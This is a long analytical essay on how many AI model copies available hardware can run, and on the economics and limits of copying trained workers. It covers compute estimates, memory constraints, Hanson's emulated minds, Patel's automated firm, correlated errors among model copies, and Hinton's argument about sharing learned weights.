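Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in two ways. One starts from OpenAI's hardware, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. About 44% of this capacity, equivalent to 480,000 H100s, was used to run models. Chips rarely reach their top speed when running models, so Epoch AI assumed they achieved 5 to 30% of it, which gives around 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

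The other approach starts from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens in total. Adding a quarter for businesses and programmers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is at least plausible, since Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

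Converting tokens into a number of workers is harder. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens in a working day, 19 trillion tokens amount to about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token does as much work as a human one. Epoch AI's alternative is based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses to do an hour of human work, which is 100,000 to one million on software tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An eight-hour day then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

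Combining these methods, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees. The interval is wide mainly because no one knows how much a GPT-5 token is worth, and this varies with the task.

Epoch AI also tried an older method, which divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. The table adds a version that uses Karnofsky's running cost.

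| What counts as one worker | Cost per day | Workers on OpenAI's 2025 inference hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A person's thinking for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Eight one-hour software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, running all day | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | About 100,000 |
| Karnofsky's AI at 10^14 FLOP/s, running all day | 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP | About 1.2 million |

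The brain-based figure is about 70 times smaller than the median of 7 million. Epoch AI puts the gap at around 500-fold, which doesn't fit its own numbers. Part of the gap arises because the brain in this calculation runs 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI's worker works eight. Correcting for that reduces the gap to about 20-fold.

Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run each copy holds up better. His 1.2 million copies, working around the clock, would work as many hours as about 3.5 million people, which is half of Epoch AI's median estimate. The much larger number in his original calculation comes from the size of the training run, 10^30 FLOP. OpenAI's 2025 inference hardware would have needed more than 270 years to do that much computation.

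Seven million digital workers also couldn't have filled seven million jobs, because people can do many tasks that GPT-5 could not do with any number of tokens. Epoch AI therefore presents that figure as a measure of capacity, which would become more meaningful as models learned to do more of those tasks.

### Memory and the number of agents

A year later, Epoch AI extended the question to the whole industry. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) looked at all the AI chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. They started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips anyone can make. This memory consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and deliver data to it very quickly. Li and Bye converted the expected shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents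 each chip can run at once.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* arrives at 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time on frontier models, the most capable ones available. These agents run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye equate the agents' hours to those of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

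Using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, raises the figure to 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. The DeepSeek figure is 11 to 58 times the number of frontier agents that could run on the same hardware, so the choice of model matters more than most of the other assumptions.

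Memory also limits how many copies can run on each chip. Copies can share the weights, but each needs its own KV cache, a record of the text it has read and written. The cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token, and it grows as the text gets longer.

Suppose the record takes 50 kilobytes per token and each agent is working with 200,000 tokens of text. Each agent's record then takes 10 gigabytes. A group of chips with 1,000 gigabytes left after loading the weights can hold 100 such agents. Doubling the text per agent cuts this to 50, even if the processors have plenty of spare capacity.

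Agents make this problem worse than chatbots do because they reread long histories of files, commands and results. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Much of what the agents processed was material they had already seen.

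The supply of memory is growing slowly. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts who expect supply to cover about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is one of the three big producers, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

Better designs have made up for some of this. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. The larger figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. An estimate like Karnofsky's, which counts only FLOP, would have missed much of the increase.

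### The falling price of a given performance

The number of copies also depends on how much computing each one needs for a given job, and this has been falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year.

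Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less. The price of a given level of performance usually falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

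If the whole 13-fold fall came from needing less computing, the hardware that supported 7 million GPT-5 workers in 2025 could have supported about 90 million at the same level a year later. The real increase is probably smaller, because some of the fall may come from thinner profit margins or cheaper chips, neither of which lets an existing chip run more copies. One reader of the article also pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall.

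Another reader argued that the price of a benchmark answer leaves out much of the cost of finished work, including failed attempts, software to check the results and a person to approve them, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly than that price. This seems likely for work where mistakes are expensive, since cheaper models do not make human reviewers cheaper.

### Whether the copies could be put to use

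Karnofsky's calculation assumes that the developer can switch its hardware from training to running copies. But a developer that stopped training would soon fall behind its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to training and experiments. Keeping half the hardware for that work would halve the number of copies, but the estimates are uncertain by far more than a factor of two.

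A developer could also rent more chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Competitors would want the rest too, so a single company might not get much of it quickly. But the total number of AIs in the world doesn't depend on which company rents the chips.

The copies can also help train the next model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, largely for AI research.

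A more serious problem is that a copy may need far more computing for difficult work. GPT-5's token counts came from software tasks it could do. If harder work took 10 million tokens per hour, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for only about 240,000 workers. Each copy would probably also need a longer history, and so more memory. The first AI to match human experts might have to reason at great length to do so, in which case its developer could run relatively few copies.

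The fall in prices is the best reply to this objection. Roodman and Bye measure the cost of reaching a given score, which includes the cost of long reasoning. If a developer could run only 100,000 copies at a new level of ability, a 75-fold fall in computing needs would raise that to 7.5 million within a year. But the measure covers exam questions and games, and projects that take weeks may not follow the same trend.

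Extra tokens don't help with work that a model can't do. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 33 to 171 million agents are therefore sessions that could run, not drop-in replacements for that many office workers. Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming human-level ability from the start, so his conclusion applies only once AI has it.

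There may also be too little work for the agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the compute in their estimate earned money at current prices, it would bring in 2.6 to 5.3 trillion dollars a year. Revenues at the leading developers have been growing fivefold a year and would reach about 1 trillion dollars by the end of 2027 at that rate. Demand would have to grow much faster than this to keep the agents busy at today's prices, and Li and Bye say there could be a glut.

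Prices will probably fall, though. Lower prices would reduce the revenue from each agent, but they would also make it worthwhile to use agents for many jobs that are too expensive to do now. A company that has already paid for its chips gains from running them as long as customers pay more than the operating cost, so most of the agents could keep working even if a glut caused heavy losses for investors.

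Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* says a glut is hard to predict because future demand for tokens depends on how capable AI becomes and how widely people adopt it. The memory shortage suggests that companies want more AI hardware than they can get. That is weak evidence against a glut, because they are buying based on a forecast of demand that could be wrong.

Agents could be a source of power without paying customers. A government or company could set its agents to work on one large problem, such as designing better chips or weapons. The limits would then be how well the work could be divided and checked. If a person had to spend one minute reviewing each hour of work, agents doing the work of 140 million full-time employees would need about 2.3 million full-time reviewers. Other agents could do most of the reviewing, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes.

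## Copying a trained worker, from Hanson's emulated minds to Patel's automated firm

Karnofsky's calculation counts copies, but copying also affects how good each worker is, because whoever makes the copies can choose which worker to copy. If a company with a thousand engineers could replace them all with copies of the best one, and if skill follows a bell curve, its whole staff would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the original average.

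### Hanson's contract lawyer

Robin Hanson worked out many of the economic consequences in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article for the magazine *Extropy*. He supposed that writing a human-level intelligence from scratch might be extremely hard, and that people might first learn to scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer. He compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine without understanding how the program works. The upload would have all the skills of the person scanned.

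Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy starts with only the lawyer's knowledge. It can borrow money for the hardware it runs on and repay the loan from its wages. Suppose contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, and the loan and running costs come to $10,000. The copy would keep $140,000, so the lawyer may well decide that its life would be worth living and agree to be copied.

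The same reasoning applies to the next copy and the one after that. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down, until it reaches the lowest wage at which any such upload would make another copy. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and copies of one woman make up a large share of the profession.

Hanson argues that wages would fall even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. There need only be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. As wages fall, the uploads willing to work for the least make up a growing share of the population, which pushes wages towards the cost of running a copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that a human may be unable to live on such a wage. Hanson thought that most people could still get richer,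 because total wealth would rise and they could own shares in the companies that lend to uploads. That depends on people owning enough capital before their wages fall.

Copying also makes longer training worth paying for. Fifteen years of training, shared among 10,000 copies, comes to about half a day per copy. Hanson expected investors to pay for an upload to learn a trade, then sell the copies' work above cost to recover what they had spent, as software companies do with programs.

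He also saw limits to copying. People learn most of what they need for a job by watching and working with colleagues, and each job is a little different, so even a copy of an excellent lawyer would need time to settle in. A large family of copies would also have less diversity of thought, which would hurt it in creative trades. He thought this sameness might help in contract law, since clients would know what they were getting.

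Today's AI came from training neural networks rather than scanning brains, but Hanson's economics requires only a skilled worker that someone can copy for the price of hardware. Unlike an emulated mind, a language model doesn't have to be persuaded to accept a low wage. Its developer decides how many copies to run and keeps the revenue. A developer with the only model good enough for a job could charge nearly as much as a human worker would, and the price would fall to the cost of running a copy only if other developers competed.

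### Patel's automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to whole companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a firm in which descendants of today's language models do every job, including management. He is 25% sure that his sketch roughly describes how such firms would work.

Patel starts with individuals and suggests that Google could have a million AI engineers equivalent to Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired engineers, with their judgment and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what people know but have never written down, such as which part of an old program breaks when someone changes it. Companies struggle to pass it on and lose much of it when people leave.

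Patel then imagines copying whole teams. A few people who work well together, like the early staff of SpaceX, are hard to replace because their skills complement each other and they have learned each other's habits. A company could put a copy of the team on each of a thousand projects. Hanson had mentioned the same possibility in 1994 and called such copies "team families". Patel also draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies don't reproduce and take over every market because they consist of people, and no one can duplicate people. If a company consisted of software, its owner could copy the whole organisation and keep the versions that did best.

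Patel's most radical suggestion is to replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on summaries that pass through layers of managers. The AI copies could set the strategy for every product and review every change to the code. This would largely remove the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. But Patel expects the problem to get worse between shareholders and the AI executives, because the executives would know everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing.

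A limited form of this is already possible, because an operator can copy an agent's weights along with the text it has accumulated on a job. Hinton's argument addresses the separate problem of combining what a thousand copies have each learned.

A copied team may be worth less than a company would expect from its record. Some of what the SpaceX engineers knew was specific to rockets and would not help much with another product. Some teams also succeed through luck, which can't be copied. If a company picks the most successful of a thousand teams, it will be selecting partly for luck, and the copies will on average do worse than the original did. The company would at least find this out quickly, because it would have results from a thousand copies instead of the single result a human company gets.

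### Whether copies cooperate better than people

Patel's firm would need its copies to work for the firm rather than for themselves. Sotala uses an argument from the economist Mancur Olson to explain why people find this hard. Olson wrote in 1965 about groups that want something that will benefit everyone, including those who didn't help.

Suppose a thousand people can each put $10 into a shared project, and every $10 produces $100 of benefits split equally among them. Someone who contributes pays $10 and gets back 10 cents from that contribution. If everyone contributes, each person gets $100 for $10, but a selfish member does better by letting the others pay. Human organisations spend a lot of effort on contracts, supervision and bonuses to deal with this problem. A copy that cared only about the group's total would contribute every time, because $100 is more than $10, and no one would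 have to check.

Carl Shulman takes this much further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). His superorganism is a group of related uploads who will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims and accept deletion because other copies will carry on. The group could save the state of a worker who is rested and at peak concentration, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output several times over. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

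The same method could produce loyalty. The group would test one saved copy exhaustively, including in staged situations, and then staff a whole organisation with copies of it. The group would soon replace each working copy with a fresh one, before experience could change its values. In a talk the same year, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general. Operators of language models already do something similar, since each new session starts from the same weights and ends when the job is done.

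But copies with identical values can still have different aims. If the original cares about her own career, each copy cares about a different career, and they may compete for the same promotion. Hanson allowed for this in his 1994 article, writing that some families of copies would be very loyal, while others "might fight constantly". Copies that care only about the company can also disagree. After a year with customers, one copy may want to spend more on repairs, while another that spent the year on the accounts may want to cut costs. They could settle much of this by sharing what they know, but that takes time, and there is more to share as the organisation grows.

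In a blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that minds with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly, because coordination depends on many other things. He adds that contracts and property rights already provide most of the gains Shulman describes, and that an upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it. Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same trained mind would coordinate a bit better than others, but he sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation.

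His best objection is that a copy that has spent a year on one task is better at it than the saved original, so replacing it with a fresh copy loses that experience. If the group keeps its experienced copies instead, they diverge, and there may be no easy way to merge them again. A superorganism therefore has to choose between workers it can trust completely and workers who have learned their jobs. Giving a fresh copy its predecessor's notes would preserve some of the experience, but the notes could also pass on whatever changed the predecessor's aims.

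In one experiment, copies of a language model easily reached agreement, but agreeing did almost nothing to make them more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of copies estimate quantities, then read each other's answers and revise their own. The spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the error that all the copies shared barely changed. Copies that revised without seeing other answers improved at least as much as those that saw them. This was an easy test of cooperation because the copies had no conflicting interests or private information.

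### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand opinions

Groups of people often make better judgments than individuals because their mistakes partly cancel out. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their judgments helps less.

Suppose N judges each estimate a quantity, and each judge's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors are spread. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/N, which approaches zero as N grows. Now suppose that every pair of errors has correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each pair then has covariance ρσ². The variance of the sum contains N terms of σ², one for each judge, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

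[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Adding judges reduces only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². To find how many independent judges would do equally well, set the result equal to σ²/M and solve for M:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, ten judges are worth 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.26, and a thousand are worth 3.33. A million would add almost nothing, because M cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the formula also applies to votes that are either right or wrong.

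Shared errors have a similar effect on checking. If each reviewer misses 10% of serious mistakes, two independent reviewers would both miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, both miss 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%, so the second reviewer still helps, but much less than the first.

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to questions whose answers people can only estimate, and measured how strongly the errors of copies were correlated. For two copies of the same model, the correlation was 0.906. A team of 30 copies had a typical error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the copies had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. The random differences between copies cancelled out, but they made up only a small part of the error. The rest came from the model's usual answer to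 each question, which all its copies shared.

Different models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

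Several later experiments measured correlations that can be used in the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models on 568 forecasting questions.

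| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 copies of one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
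| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The second row applies the measured correlation to a hypothetical group of 30. The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A company run by copies of one executive would have this problem of shared errors in every department. Patel's firm would have no human managers to disagree with the chief executive, and such managers are sometimes right. Patel expects the market to correct a firm's bad plans, but by then every department would have made the same mistake.

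People share errors too. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so even a huge crowd of them would be worth only about 3 to 10 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent ones. Replacing a thousand experts with a thousand copies therefore loses much less independent judgment than it would if the experts' opinions were all independent.

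Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. If a key is wrong on 4% of the questions, every model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong on them. For a judge that scores 92%, that could be half of its apparent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately mislabelling up to 10% of the examples barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges, but those judges make many more errors of their own. The high correlation between the best models is therefore less certain than the correlation between copies of one model.

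### Varied prompts and mixed models

Giving each copy different instructions or more randomness is the easiest way to add variety, but it does very little. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The nine judges were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a higher temperature changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Giving each copy its own method for working out the answer seemed to help a little, but the effect could have been due to chance.

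Mixing different models works better, although the added models may be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were wrong more often. On one set of examples, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies scored 93.3% on their own. On a second set, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed group did best.

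Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same trade-off. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made from each model alone, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. So a company with one excellent model and several mediocre ones would often do better to use only the excellent one, despite its blind spots.

These results concern averages and votes, but copies can also divide work or search for an answer. A thousand copies that each write a different part of a program get far more done than three, although a wrong assumption they share will appear in every part. In a search, one success can be enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of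 those right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a vote cannot pick out a right answer that only a few models give. A reliable test can, as when a programmer runs each attempted fix and keeps one that works. With such a test, more copies keep helping as long as some try something different, and shared blind spots matter only on problems that every copy gets wrong.

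## Hinton's argument that copies can share what they learn

If the best worker were copied, as Hanson and Patel imagine, each copy would start with what that worker knew, but would then learn only from its own job. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that digital minds can pool what each of them learns. He considers this a large advantage over people, and one reason to expect AI to become much more intelligent than us.

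### Mortal computation

A brain learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its neurons. Every neuron is slightly different, and learning makes use of those differences, so the connection strengths from one person's brain would be useless in another's. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Digital computers of different makes can run exactly the same model, so someone could store a model's weights, destroy every machine that ever ran it, and run it again years later on new ones.

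People can pass on what they know only by turning it into words. The listener then has to adjust their own connections until they would say something similar. Engineers do much the same between models, training one to reproduce another's outputs, and call it distillation. Education of this kind is "a slow and painful process", according to Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

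In a Hobart lecture summarised in Stellar Moments' *AI and Our Future* (2026), Hinton estimated that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits from one person to another. Two copies of a model that average their connection strengths, he said, share about a billion bits, or ten million times as many. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he gave a figure of a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections, which would make the ratio ten billion to one.

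Both figures measure how much the machines send each other, which can be far more than the copies learn. A copy works out its change from the weights, which every copy already has, and from the data it has just read, so the change can't add more information than the data contained. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a million tokens of text contain at most about 17 million bits, even if the copy needs a trillion numbers to describe what it learned. Sending the text to the other copies would use less bandwidth, but they would then have to train on it themselves.

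Digital computing makes this sharing possible but uses far more energy than analog computing. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview by Sana, Hinton says he spent his last couple of years at Google trying to run large language models on analog hardware, which might use 30 watts, like a brain, instead of something like a megawatt. On those figures, the digital hardware uses about 33,000 times as much power. He never got the analog approach to work.

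Analog chips represent numbers directly as voltages or currents, which can save much of the energy that digital chips spend on switching and moving data, according to Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. But no two analog chips are manufactured quite the same. A network can learn to work around the quirks of its own chip, and *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this ties the network to that chip, making it mortal too. AI's demand for electricity is one reason for the renewed interest in analog computing that Ulmann and colleagues report. If developers moved to analog chips to save energy, they could lose much of the advantage Hinton describes.

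### Why averaging works

The copies share what they learn in repeated rounds:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads a different part of the data and calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce its error.
3. The machines exchange these proposed changes and average them, weight by weight.
4. Every copy applies the average. All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

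One round has the same effect as a single model learning from all the data. Suppose there are N copies with equal amounts of data. Let Lᵢ(w) be the average error on copy i's data when the weights are w. The average error on all the data is then

L(w) = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ(w).

Each copy calculates ∇Lᵢ(w), the slope of its error with respect to each weight. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ ∇Lᵢ(w).

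The left side is what one model would calculate after reading everything. The right side is the average of what the copies calculated, and it leads to the same step.

The equality holds only if the copies have identical weights and each copy's result counts in proportion to the number of tokens it read. Suppose one copy reads 100 tokens with an average error of 2 and another reads 300 with an average error of 4. The simple average is 3, but the average over all 400 tokens is 3.5. This kind of mistake affected real training software. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Daniel Han of Unsloth lists the fix among the company's contributions.

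Developers already train large models this way, with thousands of chips working on different parts of the data. Hinton says this is why GPT-4 and Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person. One person reading at the pace of human thought, 8.3 tokens a second, would need about 76,000 years to read 20 trillion tokens.

The rounds must happen one after another, because no copy can begin the next round until it has the result of the current one. Adding copies makes the average more accurate, but once each round has enough data to show clearly which way the weights should move, doubling the number of copies hardly reduces the number of rounds.

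### When copies learn apart for too long

Suppose two copies of a model each have only two weights, both starting at 0. Copy A fits its data best when the first weight is 1, and copy B fits its data best when the second weight is 1. Copy A learns the change (1, 0) and copy B learns (0, 1). Averaging these changes gives (0.5, 0.5), which includes only half of what each copy learned.

This does little harm if the copies keep sharing. After the first round, each copy still has half of its lesson left to learn, so it computes another change to cover the rest.

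| Round | Weights at the start | Copy A's change | Copy B's change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.25) | (0.125, 0.125) |

After ten rounds both weights are above 0.999, and every copy has learned both lessons almost completely. But if A and B finish their training separately and average only once, they end up at (0.5, 0.5). If a thousand copies each learned an unrelated lesson, averaging once would leave each lesson at a thousandth of its strength. Adding A's and B's changes instead would give the correct result, (1, 1), but if both copies had learned (1, 0), adding their changes would give (2, 0), twice the correct amount.

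Hinton's own illustration also depends on frequent sharing. He imagines a thousand students who each take a different university course. They all end up knowing the content of all thousand courses because, as Stellar Moments reports, they kept sharing weights along the way. If they shared only at graduation, each would get a very faint impression of most of the courses.

A long separation also creates a problem that stronger changes can't fix. Suppose a network multiplies its two weights together, and the right answer is 1. One copy settles on (1, 1) and another on (−1, −1). Both are correct, but their average is (0, 0), which gives 0. Real networks have many layers whose weights multiply each other's effects, so two copies can reach equally good solutions whose average may work badly. In a talk quoted in the online notes *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says averaging makes sense because all the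 copies use the same weights in exactly the same way. This becomes less true the longer the copies train apart.

Sharing after every step is slow, though. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and sending them over a 100-gigabit connection takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds, machines in different cities would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each copy take hundreds of steps alone before the copies average their total changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same connection would add only about 3% to the training time. In the original tests, eight groups of machines matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In 2025, Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google found that, with good tuning, DiLoCo improved faster with model size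 than ordinary training did.

Model merging goes further and combines models after their separate training has ended. It works best when the models started from the same trained model and haven't changed much since. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance averaged snapshots from a single training run, which are very similar to begin with, and got better models, including some with more than 100 billion weights. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was more ambitious with its 2025 model Command A, training specialist models in areas such as code and mathematics and then merging them. Merging can therefore pool a handful of skills that a developer has chosen and tested, but pooling a year of unplanned experience from a million agents would be much harder.

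### How working models pass on lessons

In late 2026, the copies that do people's work rarely use their weights to share what they learn. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, still describes large language models as normally trained and then frozen. Anything a copy learns on the job therefore has to reach other copies as text or wait until the developer trains a new version.

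An agent might discover, for example, that a company's software tests fail unless the database is already running. If it notes this in the project's instruction file, the next copy to open the project will read it. Agents can also build skill libraries, collections of small programs that worked, each with a description of when to use it. The team of a thousand agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem had a shared database. Some products maintain such notes automatically. Engineers who studied the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found that it uses background processes to manage memory, according to *Claude Code's Source Leaks, OpenAI Exits Video Generation, Gemini Adds Music Generation*.

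Notes have advantages over changes to weights, since other copies can use them at once, different models can share them, and a person can read, correct or delete them. But a note consists of sentences, so copies that communicate this way lose most of the advantage Hinton describes. They are still better off than people, because any number of copies can read the same note in seconds, but tacit knowledge remains hard to write down.

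Long notes also slow a model down. A slide from a talk at AI Engineer shows that one H100 chip running a small model, Llama 8B, could write a total of 10,000 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context per user, but only 130 tokens a second with 128,000. If a thousand copies each added a 200-token lesson every day, their notes would fill GPT-6 Astra's context of about a million tokens in five days. Agents therefore have to search a large collection for the few notes they need, and an agent that doesn't know a lesson exists may never look for it.

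A developer can also collect records of its agents' work and use them to train the next version. This does put the lessons into the weights of every copy, but usually only after weeks or months. Updates can be much faster for a narrow task. In September 2025 the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, reported that it was updating its code-suggestion model several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. Each cycle took about two hours. The model learned from huge numbers of quick, clear judgments, which few other jobs supply.

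### What holds back continual learning

Continual learning means learning from ongoing experience while keeping what one already knows, as people do all the time. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, objects to the special name. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that all learning is continual and that the field is strange for treating it as an extra. In September 2025 he said that AI did not yet have continual learning, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025).

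The best-known obstacle is forgetting. Suppose a model does an old task correctly whenever its two weights add up to 2, and its weights are currently (1, 1). A new task requires the first weight to be 3. Training on the new task alone moves the weights to (3, 1), which add up to 4, so the model can no longer do the old task. The weights (3, −1) would work for both tasks, but nothing in the new data pushes the second weight down. Mixing in examples of the old task would push it down, so developers often keep old data and train on it again.

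Old data is sometimes too plentiful to keep. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept arriving while older ones stayed in production. Continual learning methods reduced measures of maintenance cost by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included training on only the newest data and keeping a separate model for each configuration. These models predict when machines need maintenance, a far narrower job than a language model's, but the result shows that forgetting is manageable in at least some commercial work.

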